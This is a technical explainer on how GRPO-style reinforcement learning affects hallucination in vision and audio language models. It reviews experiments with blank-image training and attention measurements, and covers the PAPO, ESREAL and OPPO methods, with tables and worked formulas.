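The average advantage is +1 for the frown ($q = 1$), 0 for the neutral face ($q = 0.5$) and −1 for the smile ($q = 0$). GRPO tends to reinforce a claim when rollouts containing it reach the right answer more often than the rest of the group. Whether the claim is true matters only if it affects how often the answer is right.

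The formula leaves out clipping, the reference penalty and differences in response length, all of which change the size of the update. A group of four is a small sample, so a false claim can coincide with right answers by chance. Such coincidences may cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a steady association between a false claim and right answers will not.

### Training on blank images

A policy can learn from right answers even without the picture. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams from the Geometry3K collection. They ran GRPO, with five rollouts per question, on the normal data and on three corrupted versions. One replaced every diagram with a blank image. Another paired each question with a random image from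 the collection. The third kept the diagram but removed the conditions and the question from the text, leaving at most an instruction, for example to answer step by step.

With a blank image, the model has to invent any detail of the diagram that the text omits. The researchers then tested all the trained models on four mathematical benchmarks (MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math) with their images intact. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

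| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| GRPO, normal data | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Training on blank images produced about half the gain of normal training for the smaller model and 86% of it for the larger one. For the larger model, training on random images scored 0.7 points higher than training on the correct images. These are all single scores without a spread over repeated runs, so that difference may be chance.

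The effect also appeared with other training data. Zhang and colleagues repeated the blank-image experiment with MMR1-V0, a mixed set of 7,000 visual mathematics problems. Blank-image training produced 83% of the normal gain for the smaller model and 88% for the larger. With CLEVR, an older set of visual reasoning questions, it produced 72% of the normal gain for the smaller model and slightly more than the normal gain for the larger.

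The models trained without text did no better than those trained on blank or random images, even though some problems could still be solved from the pictures. Many geometry diagrams print the given lengths and angles and mark the unknown quantity with a question mark. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that current training makes poor use of visual information.

Training on blank images works because the policy sometimes still answers correctly. The larger model started at 9.7% accuracy on Geometry3K with blank images. If every question were equally hard, about 40% of groups of five answers would contain at least one right answer ($1 - 0.903^5 \approx 0.40$). The true share is probably lower because successes cluster on the easier questions, but many groups would still give the policy something to learn from. After training on blank images, accuracy on them rose from 9.7% to 14.1%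 for the larger model and from 7.6% to 10.4% for the smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these successful rollouts contain sound reasoning steps built on invented details, and that training strengthens those steps. They also found that models trained on a corrupted version had no clear advantage over normally trained models when tested on the same corruption. This suggests that the models learned to reason better in general, not just to guess what a missing diagram contained. Some of the gain might also come from learning to present answers in the expected form, which a run with random rewards would help to measure.

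### Whether the trained model still uses the image

Training works without images, but the trained model may still use them. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by blanking the images in the benchmarks. The smaller model's score fell from 39.7% to 23.8% before GRPO and from 44.7% to 26.1% after normal GRPO. The larger model's score fell from 50.9% to 29.2% before GRPO and from 53.5% to 30.7% after it.

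About half of the gain from GRPO therefore remains without an image at test time (2.3 of 5.0 points for the smaller model and 1.5 of 2.6 points for the larger). Removing the image lowers accuracy slightly more after GRPO than before, so by this measure GRPO did not make these models less dependent on the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current training leads models to rely more heavily on expectations from text. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that much of what the models learn is reasoning that works with or without an image.

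MathVerse presents problems in several versions that move information from the text into the diagram. Normal GRPO raised the larger model's score by 5.0 points when the text contained most of the information, but by only 1.9 points when the text contained less, and by 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two versions that depend most on the diagram.

All these tests measure accuracy on mathematical problems, not how many false statements the reasoning contains, so the experiment can't show that normal GRPO makes false statements more common. It does show that benchmark accuracy can rise while training rewards reasoning about diagrams the model never saw.

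### Perception errors after GRPO

Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on ViRL39K, another set of visual reasoning problems, then examined the reasoning in 200 of its wrong responses on four benchmarks. They sorted the errors into misread images, faulty logic, wrong arithmetic, and conflicts between the reasoning and the final answer. Misread images accounted for 134 of the 200 (67%). In one case, the model attached the label $x$ to the wrong side of a figure. The logic or algebra was often good but began from a misreading.

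Wang and colleagues blame the GRPO objective, which gives the model no incentive to base its responses on the image. The count is consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because there is no matching count from before training. Perception errors could also make up a large share because training reduced other errors more. Suppose a model makes 50 perception errors and 50 other errors before training, then 40 and 20 afterwards. Perception errors have fallen in number but risen from 50% to 67% of the total. The count also covers only wrong responses, so it omits false descriptions in responses that reached the right answer, and those are the responses GRPO reinforces.

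### Why declining attention is weak evidence

Another explanation is that reasoning models give less attention to the image. Liu and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gave to the image, the user's instruction and the system prompt (the general instructions that precede the conversation). Compared with its non-reasoning counterpart, the reasoning model gave less attention to the image, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the instruction. Attention to the image fell further when the researchers steered the reasoning model into longer reasoning.

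Xiao and colleagues found a similar decline for sound. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. At each token of the response, the researchers added up the weights on the audio tokens in each head, took the highest sum in each layer, and averaged it over a set of deep layers:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\ \max_h \sum_{j \in \text{audio}} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}.$$

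Here $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$. The researchers call $a_t$ the audio attention mass. It starts high and falls almost to zero late in long responses, which they call late-stage modality collapse. They argue that the model is by then relying on its own text instead of the audio, which makes it confident in claims that the recording doesn't support.

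Part of this decline happens because the audio makes up a smaller share of the tokens as the response gets longer. Qwen2.5-Omni turns ten seconds of speech into about 250 tokens. If the text prompt had 50 tokens and the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the audio would get 83% of the attention at the start of the response and 20% after 950 tokens of reasoning. Each audio token would still get as much attention as each text token.

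Xiao and colleagues correct for this by comparing the average attention per audio token with the average per other token. They studied responses from Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, the reasoning model they build on, around the point where it stops describing the recording and starts to weigh the possible answers. In the 166 responses where they could identify that point, attention per audio token fell by about 27% relative to attention per other token. Longer text therefore explains only part of the decline.

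The same arithmetic affects comparisons of attention to images and instructions. A longer response should reduce attention to both, so response length alone can't explain why attention to the instruction rose in the reasoning model that Liu and colleagues studied. But if that model received a longer instruction, such as one that asked it to reason first, the extra instruction tokens could increase the total attention to the instruction.

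Low attention to the recording also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it. Once the model has written "her voice trembles", later tokens can attend to those words, whose internal vectors already carry information from the sound. A small attention weight can also have a large effect if the vector it multiplies is large.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the model actually uses audio by removing the sound partway through its response. They had Qwen3-Omni-Thinking answer 200 questions that require audio in full, then kept the first quarter, third or half of each response and had the model continue from there with or without the recording. Accuracy was 17 points higher with the recording when they kept a quarter of the response, 14 points higher when they kept a third and 6 points higher when they kept half.

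The written reasoning therefore replaces only part of the recording, even halfway through. In the runs without sound, the researchers also recomputed the vectors of the text they kept, so those vectors carried no information from the recording. The gaps thus measure the sound's total influence, whether later tokens attend to it directly or get it through the vectors of earlier text.

Neither group compares attention before and after GRPO in the same model. In one training run by Xiao and colleagues, average audio attention stayed near 0.025 over 800 steps. That run gave more weight to tokens that depend on sound but did not directly encourage attention. Attention can fall within each response without falling over the course of training.

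Models trained with plain GRPO also still depend on sound for their answers. On 200 randomly chosen questions from the audio benchmark MMAU, Xiao and colleagues' GRPO-trained model scored 70% with the right recording and 46% with silence.

### Emotion and audio models before and after training

The benchmark MEP-Bench measures cross-modal hallucination more directly, using questions about video or sound that is hidden from the model. Han and colleagues tested two emotion models trained only by imitation and two related models also trained with reinforcement learning. The first two score columns give accuracy and the last gives utilization, all in percent.

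| Model | Training | Questions about hidden video | Questions about hidden sound | Cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | Imitation | 35.0 | 26.0 | 49.1 |
| AffectGPT-R1 | With RL | 54.2 | 30.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | Imitation | 57.0 | 33.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, GRPO | With RL | 59.2 | 33.0 | 58.0 |

Scores should fall after reinforcement learning if it generally increases cross-modal hallucination, but neither model shows a clear drop. AffectGPT-R1 scores 19.2 points higher than AffectGPT on video and slightly higher on sound, while Qwen2.5-Omni's scores hardly change. With 500 questions of each kind, differences of less than about 6 points could be chance, so only AffectGPT-R1's gain on video is clear.

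These pairs are not controlled comparisons. The GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Omni learned from 5,000 examples by imitation and used the rest of its data for reinforcement learning, with rewards only for the answer and its format. The model trained by imitation alone may have used those data differently. For AffectGPT-R1, another language model judged the reasoning during training, so the reward did not depend on the answer alone. Because "no" is always the correct answer, the difference between AffectGPT-R1 and AffectGPT may simply reflect a weaker tendency to answer "yes".

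The results are still evidence against a general rise in hallucination. But the low scores on hidden sound suggest that reinforcement learning did little to change the models' tendency to infer sounds from pictures.

The questions can't measure false statements that a model makes during its reasoning. The last column shows that both models with reinforcement learning mention more of the annotated cues than their counterparts. If they also make more statements overall, they have more opportunities to say something false, even if they do no worse when asked about a particular cue.

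Xiao and colleagues also report ordinary accuracy on audio questions. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking averages 70.2% over four benchmarks. After plain GRPO on all its parameters, the average was 70.9%, with small gains on every benchmark. When GRPO changed only a small set of added parameters, the average was 69.5%, and scores fell on three of the four benchmarks. The direction of these small changes in perception may depend on such training details and on differences in how the researchers obtained the starting model's scores.

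### When to expect more hallucination

The formula for the average advantage of a claim suggests that GRPO is most likely to encourage false statements when the policy can find the answer without the evidence it claims to describe. A loud voice or the speaker's words may be enough to identify anger, and the text of a geometry problem may contain all the necessary lengths. The policy can then invent a frown or an angle and still answer correctly, and training reinforces the invented detail whenever responses containing it are correct more often than average.

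Training data in which sight and sound nearly always agree make this worse. If most angry speakers in the data frown, a policy that infers frowns from voices will usually be right about both the face and the emotion, so the reward doesn't train it to use the video. Even when it is wrong about the face, as in rollout A, the policy can earn the full reward.

When the answer depends on the claim, the same algorithm discourages hallucination. If a model is asked how many people are in a picture of four, a rollout that counts three and answers "three" gets no reward, and its false count becomes less likely. Training on such questions should improve perception, at least of the things they cover. This may be partly why the kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues note that Ocean-R1, which has the highest RH-AUC in their table, was trained on reasoning and then,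 in a separate stage, on visual perception.

Once the policy answers a question correctly in every rollout, the reward no longer affects its descriptions, so any false statements it has already learned can persist.

Longer responses can contain more hallucinations even when each statement is more likely to be true. A model that makes 4 statements about a picture, 10% of them false, produces 0.4 false statements per response on average. If training leads it to make 10 statements, 6% of them false, the average rises to 0.6. Hallucination has then increased if measured by false statements per response, but decreased if measured by the share of statements that are false.

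## How does masking an image become a training signal?

Training can discourage false descriptions only if there is a way to distinguish them from true ones. Earlier methods used other models to do this. For example, *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESREAL, which generates an image from a caption and compares it with the original. Masking methods need no outside check because they compare the policy's own predictions with and without part of the image. Training then increases the difference between those predictions.

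### Checking a caption by redrawing it

ESREAL trains a vision-language model to write one-paragraph descriptions of images. After the model writes a caption, a text-to-image model generates four pictures from it. An object detector looks for each object named in the caption, first in the generated pictures and then in the original. In one example, the caption wrongly said that an elderly man on a porch was holding a tennis racket. The detector found a racket in the generated scene but not in the original, so ESREAL gave the words "tennis racket" a penalty of −1.

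If the detector finds the object in both pictures, an image-comparison model rates how similar the two regions are. A similarity of $s$ gives a penalty of $(s-1)/2$, so a perfect match gets no penalty, but a wrong colour does. Words such as "left" get a penalty when the direction from one object to the other differs between the two pictures. ESREAL also gives a reward at the end of the caption based on how similar the whole images are. Without this reward, models learned to write very short captions, which contained little to penalize.

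ESREAL penalizes individual words, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. These word-level penalties seem to account for most of ESREAL's effect. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, count the hallucinations in 200 captions. For InstructBLIP, one of three models they trained, ESREAL reduced the average from 2.42 per caption to 1.49. Training with only the reward for whole images reduced it to 2.26.

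The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 64% to 43% for LLaVA, from 48% to 35% for InstructBLIP and from 67% to 62% for mPLUG-Owl2. Captions from LLaVA and InstructBLIP also covered slightly fewer of the objects that were present, although Kim and colleagues write that coverage improved. But naming fewer objects can't explain the whole improvement, because the share of named objects that were absent also fell (from 18% to 12% for LLaVA).

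The check is unreliable. When the researchers compared accurate captions with versions to which GPT-4 had added hallucinations, the hallucinated caption got the heavier penalty only 78% of the time. An error in the text-to-image model, the detector or the comparison model can lead to a penalty for a true statement. The method also works only for captions that describe the whole image, since the text-to-image model can't redraw a diagram from an answer such as "$x = 5$".

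### One response, two versions of the image

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization, or PAPO, is the method that Wang and colleagues built on GRPO. It keeps the reward for a correct answer and adds a signal that comes from the policy itself. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy reads the question and the full image and writes five rollouts.
2. A program checks the final answers, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual.
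3. The program blacks out about 60% of the image's patches.
4. The policy reads the masked image and the question, followed by each rollout it has already written, and computes the probability it would now give to every token.
5. Training adds the KL divergence between the predictions with the full image and those with the masked image to the objective.

The policy scores the same response twice, once with the original image and once with the masked one. Because the words stay the same, any difference between the two sets of probabilities comes from the image. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes the same procedure for the reference penalty. That penalty compares two models by scoring the tokens that one of them sampled, whereas PAPO compares one model's probabilities on two inputs.

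If $x$ is the prompt with the full image and $\tilde x$ the prompt with the masked one, the objective is

$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{clip}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big),$$

with both divergences averaged over the tokens of the rollouts. Some versions also include two entropy terms to prevent training from collapsing.

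The two KL terms have opposite signs. Maximising $J_{\text{PAPO}}$ keeps the reference penalty small and makes the masked-input KL term large. This pushes the policy's predictions with the full image away from its predictions with the masked one. In most of the GRPO experiments, $\beta$ was 0.01 and $\gamma$ was 0.02.

Suppose the policy has written "she has a" and the next word is either "frown" or something else. With the full image, "frown" has a probability of 0.6. With the masked image, it has a probability of 0.2. The divergence is

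$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the policy expects a frown because of the text and gives it a probability of 0.55 even with the masked image, the divergence is only about 0.005. Training can therefore gain much more from the first kind of "frown" than from the second.

The masked-input KL term is still 0.38 if the policy has mistaken a squint for a frown, because it measures whether a statement depends on the image, not whether it is true. Only the reward for correct answers favours true statements over false ones, and, as with plain GRPO, it does so only when the answer depends on the statement. Otherwise, a response that wrongly reports a frown can both earn the full reward and increase the KL term.

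The policy makes both predictions, so training can also increase the divergence by changing the masked-image prediction, without improving what the policy reads from the full image. In the example, raising the probability of "frown" with the full image from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the divergence from 0.38 to 0.58. Lowering the probability with the masked image from 0.2 to 0.1 instead increases the divergence more, to 0.75, by making the policy less likely to guess "frown" from a partial view.

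Wang and colleagues want the policy to prefer responses that depend on the image and earn high rewards. But the formula adds the KL term to every rollout, including those with wrong answers. When all five answers are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero, but the KL term still changes the policy. The term also applies to every token, so it encourages the policy to make words like "therefore" depend on the image as much as words like "frown".

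### The formula in the paper

Wang and colleagues estimate the masked-input KL term from the sampled tokens using GRPO's formula for the reference penalty, $r - \log r - 1$. They define $r$ as the probability with the full image divided by the probability with the masked one, which appears to be the inverse of the correct ratio.

The blog post *From Estimation to Optimization* gives the standard rule for estimating the divergence of $q$ from $p$ with samples from $q$: $r$ must be the probability under $p$ divided by the probability under $q$. PAPO samples its tokens with the full image, so $r$ should be the probability given the masked image divided by the probability given the full image. The table applies both versions to the example.

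| Sampled word | Probability, full image | Probability, masked image | Estimate with full/masked | Estimate with masked/full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frown" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| something else | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Average over samples | | | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The standard ratio gives the true divergence on average, while the printed one gives 0.62. In general, if $p$ is the distribution with the full image and $q$ the one with the masked image, the printed formula averages

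$$\sum_v \frac{p(v)^2}{q(v)} - 1 - D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

This is also zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so it still measures how much the image matters.

The choice of formula affects how hard training pushes on each token. Let $r$ be the token's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked image. The derivative with respect to $\log r$ is $r - 1$ for the printed version and $1 - 1/r$ for the standard one, so the printed version pushes $r$ times as hard on each sampled token. For "frown", where $r = 3$, the push is 2 instead of 0.67. For a token that is 100 times likelier with the full image, it is 99 instead of 0.99, so a few such tokens could dominate an update.

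That isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a good estimator of the divergence doesn't have to be a good training objective. *From Estimation to Optimization* summarises research that found this for KL penalties in language-model training. The printed version also fits Wang and colleagues' stated aim of a high ratio of full to masked probability.

The paper is also unclear about $r$, which it defines for a whole response but uses in a term inside a sum over tokens. If each of 100 tokens were 10% more likely with the full image, the ratio for the whole response would be about 13,800, so the researchers probably computed it for each token, as they do in a later analysis of collapsed models.

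The formula may be a misprint, and the code that Wang and colleagues released would show which ratio they used. Hugging Face's documentation for its *PAPO Trainer*, a separate implementation, describes the term only as a KL divergence between outputs for original and masked images. The trainer's default settings also differ from the paper's. It hides 30% of the image and sets $\gamma$ to 0.1, while Wang and colleagues usually hide 60% and found that training collapsed when $\gamma$ was 0.04.

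### Which part of the image to hide

Wang and colleagues' program divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each one independently with the same probability. At a mask ratio of 0.6, an image of 560 by 560 pixels loses about 960 of its 1,600 squares. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token. If the squares line up with the model's patches, only about 13% of the tokens would lose all four patches ($0.6^4$), and fewer than 3% would keep all four ($0.4^4$). The policy therefore receives a little information about most parts of the image, but often not enough to read a label or recognise an expression.

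The researchers hide patches because random noise in the pixels often leaves the content of a picture recognisable, even when the noise is strong.

*PAPO* also tested hiding the parts of the image that seemed most important. It ran each image through DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and added up how much attention each patch received from the others in four of the middle layers. It then hid the 60% of patches with the highest scores. The table compares this with random masking and with other mask ratios, using average accuracy in percent. All the figures appear on the project page, *PAPO* (2025), including the baseline GRPO scores on the first line.

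| Masking | 3B: general benchmarks | 3B: vision-dependent benchmarks | 3B: overall | 7B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 51.89 | 42.97 | 47.92 | 58.78 |
| Random, 40% | 52.51 | 44.12 | 48.78 | – |
| Random, 60% | 52.53 | 45.17 | 49.26 | 60.86 |
| Random, 80% | 52.57 | 44.24 | 48.87 | – |
| All black | 52.13 | 43.98 | 48.51 | – |
| Most important 60% | 52.13 | 43.78 | 48.42 | 60.47 |

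Random masking does better than masking the important regions, by 0.84 points for the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model and 0.39 points for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model. Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding whole objects encourages the policy to attend to every object indiscriminately instead of focusing on the informative parts. A random mask usually leaves fragments of each object. The policy can still recognize a triangle, for example, so the difference between its two predictions must come more from details such as the labels on the triangle's sides.

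Two follow-up analyses provide only weak support for this explanation. In the first, the researchers measured how widely each trained model spread its attention over the image, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. They expected random masking to produce more scattered attention. The averages differ by less than 0.006 in every comparison, and for the smaller model on geometry problems, random masking produced slightly less scattered attention.

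In the second, they looked at questions that the randomly masked model answered correctly and the other model got wrong. Most of the errors were misreadings of the image. But misreadings were also the most common error after ordinary GRPO, so they would probably make up most of the errors in any such sample. It would be more informative to compare these questions with the ones that only the randomly masked model got wrong.

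If the masked image is completely black, the policy can produce a large divergence just by responding to whether a picture is present, regardless of what it shows. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score with black images to this, and also found that black images make training more likely to collapse. A low mask ratio may leave so much of the image visible that even a claim based on careful reading of it keeps much of its probability.

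These differences are small, and the researchers don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. The best mask ratio leads the next best by only 0.39 points, and the three partial random masks are practically tied on the general benchmarks. The more reliable result is that every kind of mask, even the black image, improved on GRPO.

The weight of the term, $\gamma$, matters more than the mask. The 3B model's average accuracy rose from 48.55% at $\gamma = 0.005$ to 49.92% at 0.02, then fell to 34.38% at 0.04, where training collapsed.

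### How much PAPO improves accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL at two sizes and the newer Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters (2B). They used about 39,000 questions with known answers and did not first train the models on written reasoning. PAPO used the same questions and rewards as the GRPO and DAPO runs it was compared with. For each test question, the researchers averaged accuracy over eight sampled responses.

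| Model and baseline | Baseline average | PAPO average | Gain | Gain without counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | 2.88 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 2.84 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 | 8.15 | 9.00 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 | 2.46 | 2.71 |

The averages cover nine scores from eight benchmarks, because the MathVerse questions that depend most on the diagram also count as a separate test. PAPO raises the average in every comparison. The paper's headline figures are larger because they are relative gains. For example, with GRPO, the 7B model's average score rises by 2.88 points, while the relative changes on the nine tests average 4.4%.

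About 60% of that gain comes from one test, in which models count objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy on that test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other eight scores rose by an average of 1.27 points, though one of them, We-Math, fell by 1.33. Better counting is an improvement in perception, but it may not require masking, since the 7B model trained with plain DAPO scored 90.1% on the same test.

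The largest headline gain, 17.5%, is over the same DAPO model. That model's training collapsed in the later stages, and it finished with a lower average than the model trained with GRPO. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy term to delay the collapse, DAPO's average rose from 55.01% to 62.27%, reducing PAPO's lead from 8.15 points to 0.89.

Removing the reference penalty from GRPO had a similar effect. The 7B model rose from 58.78% to 61.30% without any masking, and PAPO without the penalty scored 61.47%, only 0.17 points more. PAPO was slightly worse on the general benchmarks and slightly better on the vision-dependent ones. The smaller model still benefited clearly, scoring 53.15% with PAPO and 50.18% with GRPO. Because these PAPO runs also included entropy terms, the masked-input KL term may not account for all of the gain, even for the smaller model.

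The comparison with GRPO for the 3B model is the cleanest, since neither run had entropy terms. It shows a gain of 2 points, spread over all nine tests. Wang and colleagues also compared PAPO with NoisyRollout, which adds rollouts that the policy generates from moderately distorted images and leaves the objective unchanged. NoisyRollout reached 50.61%, more than PAPO's 49.92%, although it did worse than GRPO on four of the nine tests. Combining the two methods gave 51.89%, so they seem to help in partly different ways.

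PAPO also makes training slower, mainly because the policy has to process every rollout a second time. The average step took 19% longer for the 3B model and 42% longer for the 7B one.

### Fewer perception errors

If PAPO makes the policy read images more carefully, the gain should be largest where the answer depends on the picture. Wang and colleagues inspected the questions to separate vision-dependent tests from the others. The 7B model trained with PAPO beat its GRPO counterpart by an average of 5.3 points on the vision-dependent tests and 1.0 on the others. The counting test accounts for three-quarters of the 5.3-point gain. The other three vision-dependent tests improved by 1.7 points on average, so the pattern holds without counting but is much weaker.

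The researchers also repeated their analysis of wrong responses and found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO than after GRPO. This would reduce the 134 misreadings in the original sample of 200 errors to about 93.

They then followed 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. With PAPO, 41% of the responses were correct, 24% still contained a perception error, and 25% failed for another reason. The remaining 10% are unexplained. Some of the improvement may be chance, because these models sample their responses, so it would help to know how often the GRPO model avoids the error on a second attempt. The follow-up also can't show new errors, because it includes no questions that GRPO had read correctly. New errors probably did appear on other questions, since only about a quarter to a third of the old perception errors remained but the total fell by just 30.5%, assuming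 the two counts are comparable.

This count is the closest Wang and colleagues come to measuring hallucination, although it covers only wrong responses. Their other results measure accuracy. On OCRBench v2, which tests how well models read text in images, PAPO scored about 0.9 points higher than GRPO at both model sizes (27.2% versus 26.3% for the 3B model, and 32.1% versus 31.2% for the 7B model). That suggests slightly better perception, but a model can read more text correctly and still invent details in its reasoning.

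Because the KL term applies to every token, it could also train the policy to rely on images that are irrelevant to the question. To test this, Wang and colleagues attached random-noise images to text-only questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 3B model trained with PAPO scored 40.7%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO, and the 7B models scored almost the same, at 50.6% and 50.8%. Irrelevant images therefore did not clearly harm the answers. The researchers still suggest applying the term only to selected tokens in future work.

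## How can the signal be confined to statements about what was seen or heard?

Omni-Perception Policy Optimization, or OPPO, applies the masked-input KL term only to selected parts of a response. Han and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as a way to train models that recognise a speaker's emotions from video, sound and subtitles. The method compares each clause of the model's reasoning with annotated evidence. The term requires clauses that match visual evidence to depend on the video and clauses that match audio evidence to depend on the sound. It does not apply to the rest of the response.

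### The case against a term on every token

PAPO's KL term covers the whole response, so it also affects words unrelated to the hidden modality. Han and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and sensitive to its settings, and that the policy can satisfy the term by changing all its predictions a little whenever part of the input is missing. If the prediction for every word changes under the mask, a change in the prediction for "frown" no longer shows that the claim depends on the face.

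Suppose a response has 100 tokens, ten of which describe the speaker's face. Raising the divergence by 0.05 at every token adds 5 to the total, and so does raising it by 0.5 at only those ten tokens. PAPO's term rewards both changes equally, although a small change everywhere does little to make the description depend on the face.

Few tokens depend strongly on an image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compared a model's predictions on geometry problems with and without the diagram, over about 1.05 million tokens of reasoning. The 3.2% of tokens that depended most on the diagram accounted for 74.1% of the total divergence between the two sets of predictions.

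PAPO's term does push harder on tokens that the image makes more likely. With the standard estimate, the push on a token is $1 - 1/r$, where $r$ is again the ratio of its full-image to masked-image probability, so a word that is equally likely either way gets none. But small pushes on many words that hardly depend on the image can add up to more than large pushes on the few that do. If three tokens in a response of 100 have $r = 3$ and the other 97 have $r = 1.05$, the three get a total push of 2.0 and the 97 get 4.6.

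If the term covers only statements about what was seen or heard, the policy gains nothing from changing its predictions of other words. This restriction can't rule out a general shift in predictions, because a policy that predicts every word worse when the video is missing will also predict "frown" worse.

### Extracting the cues

The training data come from MER-Caption+, a collection of clips with emotion labels and a paragraph of written reasoning for each clip. Before training, GPT-5 extracts the cues from each paragraph. Han and colleagues prompted it to write phrases of two to six words, such as "clenched fists" or "shaky voice", and to take only what the text states. GPT-5 works from the text alone, so it also extracts mistakes in the written reasoning as cues.

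The cues form three sets: visual cues $C_V$, audio cues $C_A$, and emotion cues $C_E$. The emotion cues connect the evidence to the final emotion. In the printed prompt, the researchers request only visual and audio cues, so it is unclear from the prompt how they obtained the emotion cues.

One condensed response can illustrate the remaining steps. It describes the earlier clip in which a woman asks whether this isn't just dating: "The woman is smiling and her posture is relaxed, her voice is calm and steady, so she is probably happy." To keep the example short, the response uses four of the nine cues in the human description and adds one emotion cue. The clip belongs to the test set, but training samples go through the same steps.

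### Rewarding recovered cues

OPPO splits the response at punctuation marks, which here gives three clauses. It then computes the cosine similarity between the embedding vectors $e$ of each cue $c$ and each clause $u_k$:

$$M_{c,k} = \cos\big(e(c),\, e(u_k)\big).$$

Each cue gets a score that depends on its best match among the clauses:

$$s(c) = \frac{\max\big(\max_k M_{c,k} - \delta,\; 0\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

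The threshold $\delta$ is 0.5. A cue scores 0 if its best match has a similarity of 0.5 or less, 0.5 if the similarity is 0.75, and 1 if the match is perfect. The table applies this scoring to the example, using invented similarities because Han and colleagues report none for individual clauses.

| Cue | Set | "The woman is smiling…" | "her voice is calm…" | "so she is probably happy" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
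| Slight smile | Visual | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Gaze moves downwards | Visual | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Soft, steady tone | Audio | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Long pause | Audio | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Happy mood | Emotion | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The cue reward averages the scores within each set and adds up the three averages:

$$R_{\text{cue}} = \sum_{C' \in \{C_V,\, C_A,\, C_E\}} \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c \in C'} s(c).$$

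In the example, this is 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.50 = 1.15. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{emotion}} + R_{\text{format}} + \alpha R_{\text{cue}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The format reward is 1 if the response has the required tags. The emotion reward follows Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AffectGPT-R1*, who score emotion words with the help of emotion wheels, diagrams that group specific emotions under broader ones. A program first reduces words such as "happiness" and "joyful" to a common form, then compares the predicted and annotated groups. The reward is the F1 score, averaged over five wheels.

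Suppose the annotated emotions for this clip fall into three groups and "happy" matches one of them. Precision is then 1, recall is 1/3 and the emotion reward is 0.5. The response's total reward is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 1.15, or about 2.08. If the other three rollouts also answer "happy" but mention fewer cues and get 1.7 each, this one has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. Without the cue reward, all four equally good answers would have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the policy would have nothing to learn from comparing them.

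But the reward never falls when a response makes extra claims. The example would earn just as much if it also said that the woman was waving. A clause might also resemble a cue without stating anything specific. Ten of the twelve OPPO responses that Han and colleagues print list a person's facial expression among the things the model based its conclusion on, and several of these never describe it. Whether such phrases pass the threshold depends on the embedding model, and the researchers do not report how much reward such phrases earn.

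### Masking the matching modality

The same similarities determine which tokens the KL term covers. For each clause, OPPO finds the most similar visual or audio cue, ignoring the emotion cues. If the similarity exceeds 0.5, OPPO adds every token in the clause to the visual set $T_V$ or the audio set $T_A$, depending on the cue's type.

The first clause in the example matches the smile at 0.80, so all its tokens join the visual set, including the words about her posture, which match no cue of their own. The second clause matches the steady tone at 0.85, so its tokens join the audio set. The third is most similar to the smile, but only at 0.45, so the KL term does not apply to it.

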